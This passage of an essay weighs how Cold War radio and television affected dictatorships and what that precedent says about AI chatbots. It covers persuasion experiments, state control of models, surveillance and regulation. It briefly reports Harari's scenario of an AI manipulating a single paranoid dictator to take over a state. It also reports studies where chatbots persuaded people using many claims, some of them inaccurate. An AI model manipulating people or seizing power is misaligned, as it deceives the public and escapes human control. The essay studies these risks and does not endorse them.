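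Weekly reach fell from 25.6 per cent in 1985 to 18.9 per cent in 1986. Jamming continued throughout, but Soviet newspapers and television were becoming freer and livelier under Mikhail Gorbachev. Better domestic news may have drawn people away from foreign stations more effectively than jamming did. The evidence is mixed, because in a 1987 study most of the listeners who said the new openness had changed their habits reported listening more. However, a survey of listeners would have missed people who had stopped listening altogether.

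Later research broadly supports these figures. In surveys by Russian institutes in the early 1990s, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of adults said they had listened to Western radio at some time during the Cold War. The broadcasts' effect on listeners is much less clear. Parta found that people with liberal views listened most, and credits Western radio with an important role in moving the country towards a freer society. But those listeners probably disliked the regime before they tuned in.

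### Did foreign broadcasts weaken the regimes?

In *Essays on political economy*, the economist Javier Garcia-Arenas (2016) studied how Radio Liberty affected votes in Russia's presidential election of June 1991, the country's first democratic election. Shortwave reception depends partly on the state of the ionosphere, which is unrelated to local politics. He used NASA measurements to estimate how well each electoral district could receive the station, then compared how the districts voted. Better reception helped Boris Yeltsin and hurt the communists. Placebo tests and survey evidence supported the result.

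In his summaries of the work, he describes these effects as statistically significant but does not give their size. Since Yeltsin won outright with about 57 per cent of the vote, Radio Liberty could have influenced many voters without deciding the election. The vote also took place two and a half years after jamming ended, when Russians could already read criticism of the government in their own newspapers. The result therefore shows that foreign radio can hurt a ruling party once people are free to vote against it, but not that the same broadcasts threatened the regime in 1975.

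Evidence from East Germany points the other way. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) studied the effect of West German television, which most East Germans could receive and which the government had largely given up trying to suppress. The main area without reception was the Dresden district, which was too far from the transmitters and partly cut off by the terrain. The study used a once-secret survey from the winter of 1988–89, which asked 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany".

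Viewers and non-viewers gave similar answers. But people who disliked the regime may have been more eager to watch, so Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

effect = (S₁ − S₀) / (W₁ − W₀)

S is average support for the regime and W is the share of people who watched West German television. The subscript 1 refers to districts with reception and 0 to Dresden. About 98 per cent of respondents in the districts with reception watched at least occasionally, compared with 32 per cent in Dresden. Attachment to East Germany, measured on a scale from 1 to 4, was about 0.14 points higher in the districts with reception. Dividing this by the difference in viewing, 0.66, gives an effect of about 0.22 points among people who watched only because their district had reception.

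West German television thus made people more supportive of the communist government. With controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, the effect on the three statements was between 0.19 and 0.26 points, as if every fourth or fifth viewer had moved up one step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". This was an increase of 11 to 15 per cent. Viewers were also clearly more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, so the researchers think Western entertainment offered an escape that made life in East Germany more bearable.

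Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, consumer spending, pollution and its votes in 1946, which makes it less likely that Dresden was unhappier for reasons other than its lack of West German television. An earlier survey gave a similar result for Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television also had more applications to leave the country, at 6.0 per 1,000 residents compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. But television was not the only influence, since East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest application rate of the eight districts.

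Some East German officials reached the same conclusion. Residents of Weissenberg, a town with poor reception, put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials begged the authorities not to remove it. The officials reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to emigrate. They had a motive to exaggerate, since removing the dish would have caused them trouble. But in August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

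These findings are compatible because the stations differed in content and audience. Radio Liberty broadcast mainly about Soviet politics to people who took some trouble to hear it. West German television also carried serious political news, but nearly everyone watched it, mostly for entertainment. The East German evidence suggests that a dictator can let in a great deal of foreign culture and may even gain from it, but the Russian evidence suggests that political news is more dangerous, at least once people can act on it.

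The Soviet and East German regimes both survived for decades without a complete monopoly on broadcasting. In the early 1980s a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio every week, with hardly any visible unrest, and most East Germans watched Western television from the 1960s onwards. The contentment that Kern and Hainmueller measured did not save the East German government, however, and the Berlin Wall fell nine months after their survey ended.

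## How far the precedent carries over to AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known writer to compare AI with twentieth-century mass media. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that modern mass media made both large-scale democracy and totalitarianism possible. In a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that ancient democracies were never larger than a city or a tribe because bigger populations had no way to hold a political conversation before newspapers, radio and television.

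Harari's forecast for dictatorships concerns information flowing from the population to the government. He says the Soviet Union worked less well than the United States because officials at the centre could not analyse all the information efficiently, and that replacing them with AI "might make Soviet-style centralized networks superior". He had already warned in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. Broadcasting is a poor precedent for this, since a loudspeaker in Nizhnii Novgorod sent no information about its listeners back to Moscow.

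Harari also thinks AI endangers dictators. Autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from popular revolutions, and an AI that wanted to take over a dictatorship would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". The reviewer in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it does not have. But even if AI had no aims of its own, the officials who ran it could use it to remove a dictator from power.

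*After the Eighth Great Power*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay by Lisa Klaassen, who studies AI and national security at Oxford, starts from Goebbels's 1933 speech and uses radio mainly as a contrast to AI. She argues that radio gave a regime one central channel for defining reality, while AI lets anyone fabricate convincing evidence, so people end up trusting none of it. She exaggerates radio's reach when she writes that millions of homes in remote villages heard Berlin within months, since most German households still had no radio. Her contrast also assumes that many people control AI. If one government controlled it, AI might resemble radio much more closely.

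The prediction that AI will do for dictators what radio did depends on four premises:

- Broadcasting strengthened dictatorships.
- AI persuades people at least as well as broadcasting did.
- A state can control the AI that its people use.
- No rival source of information cancels the effect.

The history supports only a modest form of the first premise. Radio helped whoever controlled it, including the Nazis' opponents before 1933, and how much it helped depended on the audience.

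### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults taking part. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

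Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation with it. Conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. A radio speech is more like the message than the conversation. A month after the experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

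Factual claims seemed to matter most. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate, but for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

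*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

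Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same instruction to use information did not make models more persuasive overall, and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive. The instruction also did little to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the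 petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

A dictator could find that second group more useful, because someone who already hates a minority needs only encouragement, not a new belief, to denounce a neighbour. But signing a petition is a far smaller step than denouncing someone, and no experiment of this kind could ethically test denunciation.

### Points and persuasion rates

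These numbers are not directly comparable with the 9.8 per cent persuasion rate of Nazi radio in 1933, because a persuasion rate measures how many people change what they do. An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved ten points and nobody changed sides, or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end of the scale to the other.

Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But the share of all participants in that group who said they would vote for her rose by only 2.1 percentage points, according to the supplement to the original study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025).

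The effects on voting intentions were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants whose chatbot argued for a candidate were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate than participants whose chatbot argued for the main opponent. These figures compare two opposing messages, so they overstate the effect of one chatbot compared with no message.

Chen and colleagues' results are easier to convert, because they also counted how many people supported a policy. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Suppose 40 per cent of participants would have supported the policy anyway. Everyone in the chatbot group received the message, so the persuasion rate would be:

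f = 0.203 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.34

This 34 per cent and the rates for Nazi radio were measured too differently to show that a chatbot is more than three times as persuasive. Volunteers in an online survey gave their opinions immediately after the conversation, whereas German voters cast real ballots after weeks of broadcasts, rallies, newspapers and street violence. The radio rates also depend on an assumption about how many people listened to each set. Such assumptions can matter a lot. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, the estimated persuasion rate rises from 0.94 to 9.45 per cent if the message reached only a tenth of the assumed audience.

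The experiments could also underestimate what a state could do. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing this intent made chatbots less persuasive on all 60 political issues tested, by at least 2 points. A dictatorship would have no reason to disclose its intent to persuade, although citizens who distrust official media might assume that intent anyway.

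### The sceptics' case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They point out that the disasters predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that mass persuasion usually fails whatever the technology. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

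Simon and Altay draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that persuasion rarely changes behaviour when it conflicts with people's incentives, preferences or values. This fits Kershaw's view of Nazi propaganda. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that persuasion is limited, based on repeated conversations with 770 people.

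Part of this case has weakened, because Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and a campaign video on the same issue in the same experiment, and the chatbots did better. Evidence that advertisements fail is therefore not enough to show that conversations will fail too. American campaigns also face opponents with comparable resources, while a dictatorship can silence its opponents. Simon and Altay say their article is about democracies, not autocracies.

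Their point about exposure is harder to answer. A chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk politics with it, and the researchers who found the largest effects doubt that many would do so for long unless they were paid. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but adds that traditional methods are still easier to scale up.

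A state that controlled the chatbots people already used would have less difficulty. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the state could slant the answers to questions they were already asking. But a slanted answer to a casual question is a much weaker message than nine minutes of argument, which is mostly what these experiments measured.

### Controlling what a chatbot says

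Soviet censors could read a radio script before the announcer read it on air, but nobody can read a chatbot's answers in advance, so a state has to control the system that produces them. The state can choose the text the model learns from, shape the model's behaviour in later training, give it standing instructions, or add a filter that blocks certain answers.

Experiments in democracies suggest that these methods could work. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another that differed only in its later training. That difference is slightly larger than the gain predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots told to argue for an assigned position did so every time. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that companies could gain power by deciding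 which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled those companies could make the same decisions.

China has written such control into law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

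Official views can also enter a chatbot without anyone ordering it. Models learn from text, and where the state controls the press, much of the news in the national language follows the official line, so even a foreign company could build a model that repeats it. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, warn that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'" and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. They were discussing elections in democracies, but the problem could be worse where censors have removed one side's case from the public record.

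Tight control has a drawback, as it did for Soviet radio. People use chatbots because they answer almost any question. A chatbot that refuses to discuss history or economics is less useful, and users may learn from each refusal which subjects the government fears. The persuasion experiments cannot show how citizens of a dictatorship would respond, because they took place in democracies, where participants could look for other views immediately afterwards.

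### Rivals to an official chatbot

Foreign chatbots could play the part that foreign radio stations played in the Cold War. China's measures let the authorities have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules, much as the Soviet Union jammed the BBC. One difference that helps the censors is that Western governments spent heavily to get their broadcasts into the Soviet Union, while OpenAI left China and Russia off the list of countries where it offers ChatGPT.

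Open-weight models are harder to keep out. Their developers publish the trained model, which anyone can copy and run, and many of the smaller ones work on a laptop. Once downloaded, a model needs no connection to a foreign server, so there is no signal to jam. These models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small one, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 to about 9 points by generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and selecting the one most likely to persuade. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

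A downloaded model is a poor substitute for Radio Liberty, however. Without an internet connection, it has no information about events after its training ended, while Soviet listeners risked trouble to hear that week's news. It may also have its own political slant, depending on who trained it.

Access to a rival foreign chatbot might not threaten the regime. People who use one mainly for homework, office work or amusement might be more like the contented East German viewers of Western television than like Radio Liberty's audience.

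### A private channel that keeps records

Radio gave every listener the same programme, whereas a chatbot can answer each user differently. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that personalised persuasion on a large scale could be "a dramatic force multiplier". Experiments so far provide little support for this prediction. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' existing opinions, and in some cases also their age, sex and politics. This made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

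Private answers also lack the shared knowledge that made broadcasts useful to the Nazis. Germans who heard the boycott call of April 1933 knew that their neighbours had heard it too. A chatbot can tell a user that the government will tolerate an attack, but the user cannot know what it has told anyone else. It is therefore less suited to coordinating people, unless they know that everyone receives the same official answer. A government that wants a crowd to act together would still do better with television or a public post.

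Unlike a radio broadcaster, a chatbot's operator can store every question people ask, including those they would not put to a friend. China's measures require providers to keep records of users who do something illegal with a chatbot and to report them to the authorities. In a dictatorship, "illegal" can include political dissent.

Harari's fears about surveillance are therefore better founded than any comparison with propaganda. He notes in the Spotmedia interview that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but could not follow everyone all the time. AI could examine far more material with far fewer people, and it would not need to persuade anyone. He says Iran already uses facial recognition to identify and punish women who drive without a hijab, for example by confiscating their cars.

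Surveillance could even make the chatbot less effective at spreading propaganda. People who know that an official may read their questions have reason to ask only harmless ones. The chatbot then has fewer chances to influence their politics, and the government learns less about what they think.

### Tworek's warning to regulators

Weimar officials put radio under state supervision to protect democracy, and Hitler inherited the system they built. Tworek concluded in 2019 that governments trying to make social media safer should be careful not to create powers that a later government could abuse. She wrote before ChatGPT existed, and neither Harari nor Klaassen applies her argument to AI.

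The precedent applies most directly to laws that let a minister decide what chatbots may say. A government that wanted to protect voters from extremism could require every model to give approved answers about elections, and an extremist who later won office would need only to change the answers. In Germany, state supervision of radio saved the Nazis time, but it may not have been necessary to their success. A government that could close the opposition's newspapers and arrest its leaders would probably have seized independent radio stations as well.

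The case for public oversight is also strong. If people cannot recognise false claims in a chatbot's arguments, they depend on the companies that train it. Even without regulation, those companies could use it to favour a candidate or a policy without telling anyone, and voters cannot remove their executives.

Some AI rules would give a future dictator fewer means of control to inherit than Weimar's radio rules did. One would require a chatbot to disclose that it is trying to persuade the user. This would limit covert influence without letting officials control the views the chatbot expresses. The experiment on disclosure suggests that such a disclosure would have some effect, though a simpler label did little. Harari proposes a ban on bots that pretend to be human, which also would not regulate what they argue. Independent researchers could test models for political slant and publish the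 results. A hostile government could abolish all these protections, but it would then have to build its own system of control.
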